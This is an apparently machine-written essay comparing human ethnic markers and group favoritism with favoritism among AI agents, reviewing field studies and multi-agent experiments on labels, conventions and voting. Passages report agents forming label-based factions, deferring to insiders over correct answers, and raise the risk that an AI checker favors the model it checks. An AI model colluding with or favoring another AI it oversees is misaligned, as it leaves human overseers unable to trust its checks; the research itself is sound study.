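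This fits the coordination account better than the experiment first suggests, although the survey did not cover teamwork. Malagasy buyers and sellers everywhere also follow much the same conventions, so they have little to coordinate in the market, and a grain trader there would not need to listen for accents. When they trade maize, for instance, the buyer and seller each put one grain in their mouth for every ten measures, to keep count.

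The cooperation account also offers a possible explanation. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, agents benefit from helping their own color because those who share a color are likely to be relatives. In southwestern Madagascar, intermarriage is common and some clans have Masikoro, Mikea and Vezo branches, so someone who helped only her own ethnic group would refuse to help some of her relatives.

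Neither explanation accounts for why the markers persist. Tucker and colleagues consider whether the markers help young people find someone to teach them local skills. Knowledge of farming, foraging and fishing did vary more with the environment where people grew up (*F*ST of 0.112) than with ethnicity (0.07). But strangers from distant villages could read the markers, which suggests that they indicate ethnicity rather than local knowledge.

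Some of the clothing may just be practical. Vezo women wear a paste to protect themselves from the sun while gathering food on the reef, and Masikoro men wear flannel capes to keep warm while guarding cattle at dusk. Hairstyles are harder to explain this way. Tucker and colleagues suggest tracking the markers over time, since practical clothing should change with technology and signals should change with fashion.

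### Norms and raids in Kenya

In northern Kenya, ethnic groups differ more and are much less willing to help each other. For *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) surveyed 759 people from nine clans of the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, four herding peoples who compete for pasture and water. Most of these peoples raid each other's livestock, and in one Turkana area raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men.

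Participants said whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, on subjects such as raiding, family life and punishment. Nearly all also heard 16 stories in which the main character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and judged whether the character had acted rightly. Depending on the participant, the stranger came from the main character's own clan, a different clan or a different ethnic group.

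The last column of this table translates each *F*ST into a norm on which two equally large groups lean in opposite directions:

| Groups compared | Cultural *F*ST | Shares holding such a norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Clans or territorial sections of one Kenyan people** | 0.002–0.058 | From 52% and 48% to 62% and 38% |
| **Different Kenyan peoples** | 0.087–0.215 | From 65% and 35% to 73% and 27% |
| **Malagasy ethnic groups** | 0.04–0.07 | From 60% and 40% to 63% and 37% |

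The Malagasy groups thus resemble clans of one Kenyan people more than they resemble separate Kenyan peoples, though the two surveys asked different questions.

Participants approved of cooperation less when the groups differed more. An increase in *F*ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would approve of it. When Handley and Mathew analyzed each category of norms separately, differences over raiding predicted cooperation best. Differences over cultural markers had a smaller effect, and the other categories had no significant effect.

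The coordination account would explain a link between similar norms and cooperation, since people who follow the same rules are easier to deal with. Handley and Mathew favor a different explanation, in which competition between groups spreads norms that benefit the group. Suppose one population forbids stealing from anyone who follows its norms, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. The first population loses less to theft, so it grows faster, attracts migrants and gets imitated. Over time, the rules about whom to help come to cover people who share a culture.

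Handley and Mathew reject the coordination explanation because the people in their stories give something up when they help or refrain from stealing, unlike players in a coordination game. This is a good objection to the simple coordination account, but it doesn't work against the version in which punishment makes helping a convention. Handley and Mathew themselves assume that groups enforce their norms and mention that Turkana warriors beat and fine age-mates who show cowardice in a raid.

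Punishment alone doesn't explain why Turkana norms forbid raiding nearly a million other Turkana but allow raiding neighboring peoples. Competition between groups could explain this. The Turkana and their neighbors know how much harm the raids do, and their elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the norms that encourage raiding persist.

Handley and Mathew point out that in large groups *F*ST roughly equals relatedness, the *r* in Hamilton's rule, though here it measures shared culture instead of shared genes. At 0.215, the highest value they found, the rule would favor help if its benefit were more than about 4.7 times its cost. The largest genetic *F*ST in a study of 27 neighboring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002, which would require a benefit more than 500 times the cost. Competition between groups can therefore act much more strongly on cultural differences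 than on genetic ones. Even so, it would not sustain help worth three times its cost, as in the grain trader's dilemma, unless something else, such as punishment of those who don't help, also gave helpers an advantage.

Handley and Mathew's stories usually did not name the other ethnic group, and the researchers assigned the same average *F*ST to everyone who heard about an unnamed group. The analysis therefore mainly compares cooperation with one's own ethnic group to cooperation with outsiders in general. It can't show that the Turkana, for example, are more cooperative with whichever neighbors resemble them most.

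The Samburu, the one outside group that the stories named, are an exception to the pattern. Rendille participants endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although their own norms were closer to those of other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the Samburu, so a group's usefulness as an ally can evidently matter more than the similarity of its norms.

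### Markers where groups meet

McElreath and colleagues predict that ethnic differences will be strongest at boundaries. According to Moya, the evidence from Huatasani does not support this. Clothing there hardly distinguishes the two language groups, and it does not distinguish the men at all. City dwellers in the region described Aymara speakers as rebellious and Quechua speakers as lazy, but people at the boundary mostly said only that the other group spoke differently. When Moya pressed them, some agreed that the Aymara were more united.

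Moya later collected data in four other districts, where most communities speak only one language. In preliminary results, language mattered more. Residents of Aymara-speaking Huancané live equally close to a Quechua-speaking district and an Aymara-speaking one, but felt more comfortable with people from the Aymara-speaking one. People in Quechua-speaking Putina felt more comfortable with Quechua speakers in Taraco than with Aymara speakers in Huancané, who live nearer.

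Huatasani may not meet the model's conditions, which could explain why this result looks like the reverse of the prediction. About 70 percent of people there have married across the language boundary or have godparents on the other side. In the model, that much mixing can leave a single set of norms, so markers no longer show which norms a person follows. Comfort also measures preference rather than how sharply people mark themselves, and people in Putina may know fewer Aymara speakers. A proper test would need to compare markers and norms at several distances from a boundary, and Moya had not yet analyzed how norms varied across the districts.

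The Malagasy markets pose a different problem, because people marked their group less clearly there, where the groups meet. Tucker and colleagues suspect that poorer groups dress like those with more bargaining power. Mikea, who say that Masikoro try to trick them, keep their best clothes for market day so that they can pass as Masikoro. In the coordination model, people do worse if they fake a marker, but when everyone in the market follows the same conventions, a Mikea seller risks little by hiding who he is and may get a better price.

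Bargaining power may also affect whether a group keeps its norms after contact with another group. Bunce and McElreath studied the Matsigenka, an indigenous people in the Peruvian Amazon, and the neighboring Mestizos, most of whom are settlers from the highlands. They put 14 questions about norms to 74 residents of a Matsigenka community and 87 residents of two Mestizo towns. Even Matsigenka who often traded with Mestizos or worked for them showed little sign of adopting their norms. Matsigenka who had attended Mestizo schools were more likely to hold Mestizo norms as adults.

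Bunce and McElreath argue that people adopt the other group's norms when they have little power to insist on their own. A worker who can choose between employers can look for one who accepts his norms, while a pupil has much less choice. They accept that learning in childhood may also contribute, since pupils are young. Either way, the Matsigenka show that neighboring groups can keep different norms while doing business with each other, as the coordination model requires.

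### Causes that follow the same line

In most of these places, ethnic boundaries coincide with other social boundaries. Two Turkana share more norms than a Turkana and a Borana do, but they may also have more relatives in common, have fought on the same side, and answer to people who would punish them for robbing each other. Any of these could make them more willing to help each other.

The importance of raiding norms in the Kenyan study shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Norms about raiding could make people refuse to help outsiders, or a history of raids could produce both the norms and the refusal. Cultural differences also had a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance, so the two are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms predicted cooperation best even though they were the norms least closely tied to distance (a correlation of 0.63). This is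 a fair argument that distance isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't address past conflict.

Moya adds that a boundary may outlast whatever created it. The ancestors of Quechua and Aymara speakers could have had different norms when they arrived, and the groups could have kept their separate languages after those norms blended. An observer today would then find a clear boundary but little difference in behavior across it.

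Places where the possible causes vary separately are therefore the most useful. In Huatasani, language does not line up with kinship, religion or occupation, and by itself it seems to matter little. The Rendille and Samburu have different norms but are at peace. Artiles (2026), in *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, uses the forced resettlement of native Peruvians in the sixteenth century as a natural experiment on what happens when ethnic groups have to live together. Diversity harmed long-run economic development less where people had a history of economic exchange. That history could have taught them each other's conventions or given them more to lose by refusing to cooperate.

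## What each explanation predicts about populations of AI agents

The causes that coincide at most ethnic boundaries are easier to separate among AI agents. An experimenter can change an agent's label, retrain it with new partners or make a hundred copies of it, and leave everything else alone. To apply the two accounts to such agents, we need counterparts for the parts of the models:

| In the models | Among AI agents |
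|---|---|
| **Marker** | Model name, provider, message style |
| **Convention** | Message format, division of work, bargaining habit |
| **Imitation or reproduction** | Training on rewards, operators copying successful agents |
| **Kinship** | Copies of one model |

The idea of group markers applies easily to AI agents. An agent can find out which model a peer runs on from its own instructions, message headers or the peer's name, as Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

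Conventions are easier to measure among AI agents than among people in a village. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats two agents' conventions as compatible if the agents score well together. A researcher can therefore pair every agent with every other and see whether agents from the same provider share a convention.

Training AI agents on rewards only loosely resembles imitation. When Ozaita and colleagues replaced imitation with learning from rewards, markers became linked to behavior less often than in the 2003 model. Copying a whole AI model is closer to what Hales and Edmonds assumed, because the copy takes on every trait of the original.

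Copies of one model are like relatives, but two copies may work for rival firms, and training doesn't normally reward an agent for a relative's success. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) tested the effect of adding such a reward in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They gave 64 learning agents six artificial genes each and had them play prisoner's dilemmas with opponents they could recognize. Agents rewarded only for their own payoff all learned not to help. They then added the opponent's payoff to the reward, multiplied by *h*, the share of genes the two agents had in common. Helping therefore changed an agent's reward by *hb* − *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the opponent and *c* is the cost to the helper. Agents learned to help when this was positive, as in Hamilton's rule. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, they helped opponents who shared at least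 three of their six genes.

The result follows almost directly from the reward, so it doesn't show that training makes agents care about their copies. A developer would have to reward agents for one another's success, for instance by scoring a team of copies on its joint performance.

The analogy is weakest for labels. A person needs years to acquire an accent, while a developer can rename a model by editing one line. A platform could also issue labels that nobody can forge, so the reliability of labels is partly a design choice. Language models also differ from simulated agents because they have learned from human writing, which often discusses groups.

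### Agents trained apart

Agents that train separately often fail to coordinate even when they want exactly the same thing. In Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, two agents prepare dishes together and share every point. Researchers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent practices only with copies of itself. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compare earlier self-play results with those of language models that wrote and tested a program to play the game. These are average scores in two of the kitchens:

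| | With its own copy | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, first kitchen** | 172 | 36 |
| **Self-play, second kitchen** | 154 | −55 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, first kitchen** | 198 | 191 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, second kitchen** | 138 | 137 |

The self-play agents all learned by the same method, but runs that differed only in their random starting points produced agents with incompatible habits. A label for the training run would therefore be a very good marker of which agents are compatible, while the name of the training method would be useless.

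On the coordination account, a self-play agent in the first kitchen should give up as many as 136 points to work with its own copy, but a program written by GPT-6 Astra should give up no more than 7. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by models from different providers worked well together, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best pair. If agents favor models from their own provider because they share conventions, this favoritism should be weaker among the newest models than among older ones.

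In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) show that older models adopted incompatible conventions. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the usual or natural one.

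If *s* is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice does, signaling earns 20*s* − 10 on average, and showing him the animal earns 5. Signaling is therefore better only if *s* is above three quarters. If a provider label raised *s* above that level for insiders, Alice would have a reason to signal to them and show everyone else the animal.

But agents that share a model don't always share a convention. When Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, the models coordinated less well. The share of games in which GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave no information about the animal. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports a similar result from testing 32 models on mazes, where models that did well alone did worse when working with a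 copy of themselves.

### One market with two providers

Suppose a market has 100 agents from provider A and 100 from provider B. On a joint job, each partner earns 1, plus 0.5 if both use the same message format. Ninety percent of A's agents use one format and 90 percent of B's use another. Agents can also do each other favors, such as lending computing time. Each favor costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient.

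The coordination account predicts that agents will pay up to 0.40 to work with their own provider's agents, as the grain trader would. If everyone learns a common protocol, outsiders become as good to work with as insiders, and the preference should fade. If the experimenter instead reassigns formats so that they no longer follow the provider, agents should stop choosing partners by provider and look for another cue to the format. An agent assigned to an outsider has no reason to do the job badly, because a mismatch lowers both partners' payoffs equally.

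The cooperation account predicts that agents will do favors for agents from their own provider but not for others. A common protocol wouldn't change this, because an agent can understand an outsider's request and still refuse it.

Whether such favors last should depend on how operators copy agents. If an operator scatters copies of the top earners across the market, agents that accept favors and never return them spread, because they save 1 each time. If each copy instead joins the original's team and deals mostly with teammates, helpers can survive, as they do on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. If favoritism serves to avoid miscoordination, where the copies go shouldn't matter as long as labels still predict formats. An experimenter could therefore change only where the copies go and see whether favoritism disappears.

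The two explanations also make different predictions about agents that lie about their group. If agents use labels to decide whom to do favors for, a B agent that never helps others gains by calling itself an A. But if agents only work together on joint tasks, the same lie usually pairs the B agent with partners that use a different format from its own.

### Favoritism without a function

Language-model agents might favor their group for neither reason. They may copy what people do in their training text, or what they have just seen other agents do, even if nothing ever selected that behavior for its benefits. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) attributes favoritism in minimal groups to patterns learned from human data, while *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) attributes it mainly to agents copying the behavior they observe. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) suggests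 that alignment training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text, may contribute. It also suggests that training agents together could reinforce favoritism by rewarding collaboration.

If this is right, favoritism should change when the wording or the examples change, even if the payoffs stay the same. These are the predictions for the market with two providers:

| Change to the market | Coordination account | Cooperation account | Copied behavior |
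|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone learns one protocol** | Favoritism fades | Refusals of favors remain | Favoritism remains |
| **Formats no longer follow provider** | Favoritism follows format | Favoritism follows label or kinship | Favoritism follows label |
| **Copies start among strangers** | No change | Favors disappear | No change |
| **Agents write their own labels** | Little reason to lie | False labels spread | Little reason to lie |
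| **Examples show equal treatment** | No change while formats differ | No change if helping is a fixed rule | Favoritism fades |

The last row is the least decisive. An agent that helps insiders because it expects favors from them could also change its mind after watching them treat everyone alike. Human writing about groups may itself reflect a history of coordination or cooperation, so we can't learn why people favor their own group from a model that copies the behavior.

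### Agents that learn to choose by color

Agents that learn only from rewards aren't trained on human writing, so any favoritism they show must come from their own experience. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents in a world where they collect resources and then pair up. Both agents in a pair earn more when their collections are more alike. The agents' own colors don't affect the reward.

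In the standard version, agents spent about half their episodes with only agents of their own color and half in groups split six to two by color. Occasionally, the researchers froze a copy of an agent and had it choose between a red partner and a blue one.

Agents came to prefer their own color, but the preference declined as training went on. It was strongest when agents of different colors never met. It was also very strong when a wall let agents see the other color but not interact with it, and it disappeared when the layout forced most meetings to be between agents of different colors. Making the two colors more alike weakened the preference.

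Köster and colleagues conclude that familiarity is enough to produce favoritism. This counts against the coordination account because the agents were playing a coordination game and gained nothing by favoring their own color. The evidence is weakest for groups that never met, since agents trained apart may learn to collect different resources, and color would then predict which resource an agent collects. Pairing agents from the two groups and comparing their scores would show whether this happened.

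In another version, one agent in each group froze its partners for longer than the others did, which made it a worse partner. When the delay was moderate, agents were better at avoiding the bad partner in their own group than the one in the other group. Runs where this gap was larger also had more favoritism (correlations of 0.63 and 0.58, each across 13 runs). This resembles Montrey and Shultz's model, in which agents blame all outsiders for what one outsider did.

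Agents can also keep relying on a marker after it stops being useful. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) built a stag hunt in which six agents pair up to row boats across a river, eight times per episode. Rowing together is fast but fails if the partner won't cooperate. One learning agent trained with partners whose color, purple or teal, predicted to varying degrees whether they cooperated. The researchers then stopped its learning and moved it to a community where color did not predict cooperation.

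They measured its choices with a discrimination index. If *PC* and *PD* are the shares of races with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and *TC* and *TD* are the same for teal, the index is

*D* = |*PC* − *PD*| + |*TC* − *TD*| − |*PC* − *TC*| − |*PD* − *TD*|

An agent that always picks purple and ignores behavior scores −1, and one that always picks cooperators and ignores color scores 1.

Choosing by color made sense in the first race, when agents knew nothing else about their partners. By the eighth, they had had many chances to see who cooperated, but the index was still negative and the agents earned less as a result. Agents with a memory did only slightly better than those without. Agents discriminated more when color had been more strongly linked to behavior in training.

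This supports the coordination account's claim that agents pick up markers because the markers predict behavior. But the agents preferred the color whose members had cooperated in training, whether or not it was their own. The experiment also counts against the prediction that favoritism fades once the difference that caused it is gone. Developers often deploy models without further training, so a provider preference could similarly outlast the format differences that produced it.

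Expecting a difference can even create it. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to gather wood or stone and sell it to a buyer, which was also a learning agent. A sale required two units and a correct guess by the buyer about what the seller was offering.

Suppose the buyer guesses "wood" 90 percent of the time for anyone in a group made up mostly of woodcutters. A skilled miner in that group, who finds stone on 95 percent of tries, needs about 12 turns to gather and sell two stones, and ten of those turns go to selling. If the miner finds wood on one try in five, it needs about 11 turns to gather and sell two units of wood. It therefore does slightly better by gathering wood, which confirms the buyer's guess. Gelpí and colleagues found that such expectations pass to new agents. So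 if two providers' agents have different conventions, a researcher can't assume that the difference came before the favoritism.

The effect of a bias on a whole population also depends on how many agents have it. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Neirotti, Citton and Vicente (2026) gave simulated agents arbitrary labels and made some of them overestimate their agreement with their own group. Depending on the strength of this bias and the share of agents that had it, the population could polarize without regard to labels, discriminate by label, or even favor the other group.

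### Remedies and wrong diagnoses

If agents favor their own group to avoid miscoordination, giving all agents a common protocol should reduce the favoritism. Chirra and colleagues tested something close to this in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving hints and the top score is 25. They used a separately developed bot that follows conventions human players use. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without a description of these conventions averaged 19.50 with one another and 14.87 with the bot. After the model had read the conventions, the averages were 20.80 and 20.25. The advantage of a partner from the same model fell from 4.63 points to 0.55, so the coordination explanation predicts that favoritism should shrink too.

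General advice helps less than a specific convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave models a short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions, Alice reliably paid for the certain payoff of 5 in the game with the cat and the dog. But the models also played safe in games where they could have worked out a convention together.

A common protocol would do little if agents were refusing to do costly favors. An operator could instead pay agents for favors, reward them for the whole market's results, or share records of each agent's conduct with all providers' agents. The operator would also have to verify labels, since agents could benefit from false ones. These measures would not fix mismatched conventions. The self-play agents in the kitchen game already shared every point, yet they averaged −55 with unfamiliar partners.

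To help agents that judge by an outdated marker, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tried making good conduct easier to see by putting a crown on every agent that had cooperated in the last race. When the crown stayed visible until the next choice of partner, agents on average chose by behavior more than by color, except when color had predicted behavior perfectly in training. The crowns were always accurate, and the researchers warn that a false or malicious signal could do harm. Köster and colleagues' results suggest that more contact would help when unfamiliarity causes the favoritism.

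If agents are copying human talk about groups, the simplest remedy is to hide the labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend. But this could do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. An agent that knows both formats in the market can use its partner's label to pick the right one and earn 1.45 per job, compared with 1.25 without labels. The loss could be larger if agents use labels to decide whom to make sacrifices for. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, for example, hiding colors nearly ended cooperation when helping required a large sacrifice.

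It therefore makes sense to compare same-provider pairs of agents with mixed pairs before choosing a remedy. If mixed pairs work together just as well, a current difference in conventions can't explain the favoritism, and a new protocol probably won't fix it.

Operators may not want to remove every refusal to cooperate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, citing earlier work, that many approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another. A company that uses one provider's model to check another's work needs the two to understand each other, but it doesn't want the checker to favor the other model. A common protocol would help that company, but rewarding the models for each other's success could make the checks worthless.

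## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the market with two providers, where labels, message formats and favors can vary separately. Two studies from autumn 2026 come closest. Chen put agents in arbitrary groups and had them share points, while Del Giudice and colleagues told agents which model family their peers belonged to and had them vote. Both found strong favoritism, although the agents gained nothing by it.

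### Sharing points with insiders and outsiders

Each of Chen's societies had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society so that they carried no meaning. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group. A log recorded what the agent had given, what it had received and from whom, and everyone's group. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, showing or hiding the labels and the log.

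In one version of the decision, the agent splits ten points between an insider and an outsider and can keep none, as in the classic minimal-group task. In the other, it can also keep points, so giving them away leaves it with fewer. Chen measures favoritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's.

The label effect is the favoritism that labels add when the agent has no log. The history effect is the further favoritism that the log adds when the labels are already visible. These are the results for six of the eighteen models:

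| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4.1-mini** | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

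In most models, labels alone produced a lot of favoritism when giving was free, but much less when it was costly, and history then had more influence than labels. History added little when giving was free, partly because many models already gave the insider nearly everything.

The wording of the costless task caused some of the label effect. The prompt included a sentence saying that the agent would receive nothing, regardless of its choice. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of decisions that gave one candidate all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter. When Chen let the agent keep points, such decisions disappeared. Chen thinks a costless choice between two groups encourages a model to play the part of a group member.

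The log also made agents more generous to everyone, which inflates the history effect. If an agent that gives away 6 points and favors the insider by 1.84 gave away all 10 in the same proportions, its favoritism would rise to about 3.1. Favoritism on gpt-4.1-mini actually rose to about 5.6, so generosity can explain perhaps a third of the increase.

It is also unclear how much of a sacrifice the costly version required, because the agents couldn't spend the points they kept. Without a log, most models kept between a third and nearly all of their points, so they treated them as worth having, but they may have been imitating someone who wants points.

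### Copying the group

To find out what agents were taking from the log, Chen replaced it with scripted histories. In one, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. A fourth had each group favor itself, except that the particular insider the agent would later judge had been stingy to it and the particular outsider had been generous. This is the favoritism that followed in the costly task, with labels hidden:

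| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-4.1-mini** | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
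| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favoritism nearly vanished after an even-handed history and reversed when the agent's own group had favored outsiders. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they observed in their group. The reversal also answers the objection that the models are reproducing minimal-group findings from their training data, since a model doing that would not be expected to favor outsiders.

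The last column shows that a record of how each person behaved can outweigh the group's behavior. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy insider.

Some of what Chen calls conformity could be repayment. Insiders who give most of their points to the other group give the agent little, so an agent that rewards generosity would stop favoring them. But most models also favored insiders when the log showed only the models' own past choices, so they had nobody to repay. In that test, at least, they seem to have been continuing a pattern.

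Repayment can also extend to a whole group, as in Yamagishi's theory of returned favors. After ten rounds, gpt-4.1-mini favored strangers who carried its group's label, and history accounted for 3.49 points of that favoritism. It could have been copying its group's behavior or returning the group's generosity. When Chen offered agents a free move to a richer group, almost all declined, typically explaining that "members have consistently reciprocated my support." This sounds more like repayment than conformity, though a model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

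Chen's test of betrayal also doesn't settle whether agents favor their group because they conform to its rule or because they hope for fair treatment. Two members of an agent's group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's later favoritism toward the group was 2.3 if nobody responded, 6.1 if the culprits apologized, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand should increase favoritism in either case, because it shows what the group's rule is and suggests that the group will protect the agent.

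### Models that split evenly

In the unscripted experiment, GPT-6 Astra split its points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. Every copy in its societies started by splitting evenly, so each was shown only even splits and continued to make them. Its fairness depended on this history, because it favored insiders by 5.61 points after a scripted history in which groups favored themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much the same way.

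Claude Opus 5.5 copied selectively. It favored outsiders when its group had done so, but hardly favored insiders even when everyone else did.

These three models show that conformity can't explain how favoritism starts. Something has to make agents treat the groups differently in the first round, and in most models the group label does so even though it carries no information. The difference then grows as agents copy or repay one another. A society made up only of Astra agents would probably continue to treat the groups equally, but the same agents might start to favor one group if they joined a society where others already did.

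The results for the weaker models also depend on wording. Chen rewrote the prompt in four ways, and a version in plain prose removed gpt-4.1-mini's history effect in the costly task (from 3.77 to −0.10 points) and reduced GPT-4o's (from 2.45 to 0.58). Nine stronger models showed a history effect above 2 points under every wording, so the general claim about history should rest on those models.

### What the points say about the two accounts

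Chen's task has no convention to match, so agents have no need to coordinate. The results show that an agent can still favor insiders, which the simple coordination account doesn't predict. The task doesn't test whether agents would use labels to avoid miscoordination.

The task isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because a recipient gains only what the giver loses. An agent that gives away three points therefore doesn't increase its group's total. The favoritism in Chen's societies looks like parochial help, but it didn't produce the group gain by which the cooperation account explains such help.

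The results with scripted histories are harder to reconcile with a fixed rule of helping one's own color, like the one Hammond and Axelrod's agents inherit, because an agent with that rule would have favored insiders after every script. Chen's agents behave more like people who help insiders because they expect insiders to help one another, and who stop when that expectation changes.

Labels still matter when agents meet strangers. After Chen moved agents to a new group, those on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one, even though it was the old group that had treated them well. On several models, agents kept rewarding the old members they knew, relying on memory rather than labels.

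### Electing a leader and removing a peer

Del Giudice and colleagues' agents had to agree on a decision instead of dividing points. The agents came from up to five families of open-weight models, including Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. In the leader election, each agent votes for a candidate every round and messages two peers of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.

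In the exclusion game, agents vote for a peer to remove, and removing one requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of the smallest family before time runs out.

The researchers showed some groups no labels and others each agent's true model family. For a third set of groups, they shuffled the family names, so a Qwen model might be told it was a GPT. They also repeated the tests with colors instead of family names.

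The researchers measured factions by looking at whose votes agents adopted. If agent A tells agent B that it is voting for agent 3, and B votes for agent 3 in the next round, the link between A and B gets stronger. A program without access to the labels then groups strongly linked agents into clusters. The faction score is about 0 if the clusters match the labels no better than chance, and 1 if they match exactly. Agents that never write to each other can't form a link, so the score depends on whom agents contact as well as whom they follow.

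These are the scores for nine agents in three groups of equal size:

| Labels the agents saw | Groups compared with the clusters | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **True family names** | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| **Shuffled family names** | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| **Shuffled family names** | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| **Shuffled colors** | Colors shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
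| **Shuffled colors** | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The factions followed whatever labels the agents received. They also appeared with 12 and 25 agents, but never without labels. A model's real family hardly mattered, perhaps because the models often can't identify it. They named their own family 35 percent of the time when the researchers asked without giving a label, and repeated a false label 78 percent of the time when they had one.

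The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes a similar result for single models. Chatbots linked their own names and companies with positive words, but this preference disappeared when their instructions didn't identify which model they were.

### The price of knowing who is who

Labels made the groups less successful. These are the percentages of runs that ended in a decision:

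| | No labels | Shuffled names | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader election, 9 agents** | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| **Leader election, 12 agents** | 99 | 96 | 86 |
| **Leader election, 25 agents** | 99 | 85 | 84 |
| **Exclusion, 9 agents** | 100 | 95 | 89 |
| **Exclusion, 12 agents** | 83 | 58 | 50 |
| **Average** | 96 | 86 | 81 |

The average leaves out the exclusion game with 25 agents, in which only 8 of 100 groups succeeded without labels and none succeeded with them. Labeled groups that succeeded also tended to take longer. A leader election with nine agents lasted about ten rounds with true names and seven without labels.

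True names did not help groups more than shuffled names did, and on average groups with true names did slightly worse. If models from one family shared conventions that made agreement easier, true names should have helped more. This is evidence against the idea that the agents favored their own family because doing so avoided miscoordination, though they might still have expected that it would.

The researchers also had groups answer 198 graduate-level science questions by electing a leader whose answer would count for everyone. Groups of nine were right 75 percent of the time when labels showed the agents' true names, and 82 percent of the time without labels. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable." It then heard the wrong answer from two Qwen agents and switched to that answer.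 The group elected the candidate this agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

That agent was using a label to judge competence, not making a sacrifice for an insider or trying to match a convention. This is closer to the trust people place in a familiar accent.

### Labels as focal points

When many options are equally good, people often settle on one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Two friends who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. The agents in the leader election had a similar problem, since any leader would do as long as enough of them chose the same one. They may have used labels to narrow the choice.

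The agents' messages support this. Without labels, no message named a model family in the games with 12 agents. With true names, about 60 percent of messages in the leader election named one. One Qwen agent that had been told it was a GPT switched its vote to another supposed GPT, writing that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

But a family name is a poor focal point because it leads different agents to different candidates. With nine agents in three equal families, a leader needs seven votes. Two families have only six, so members of all three have to agree. With 12 agents in four equal families, a leader needs nine votes, as many as three whole families have. If each family quickly unites behind its own candidate, the group can end up further from a decision.

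Labels did about as much harm in groups with one large family as in groups with families of equal size, even though everyone in the unequal groups could have backed a candidate from the largest family. A cleaner test would give one agent a silver label and everyone else a teal one. If agents use labels as focal points, they should elect the silver agent almost at once.

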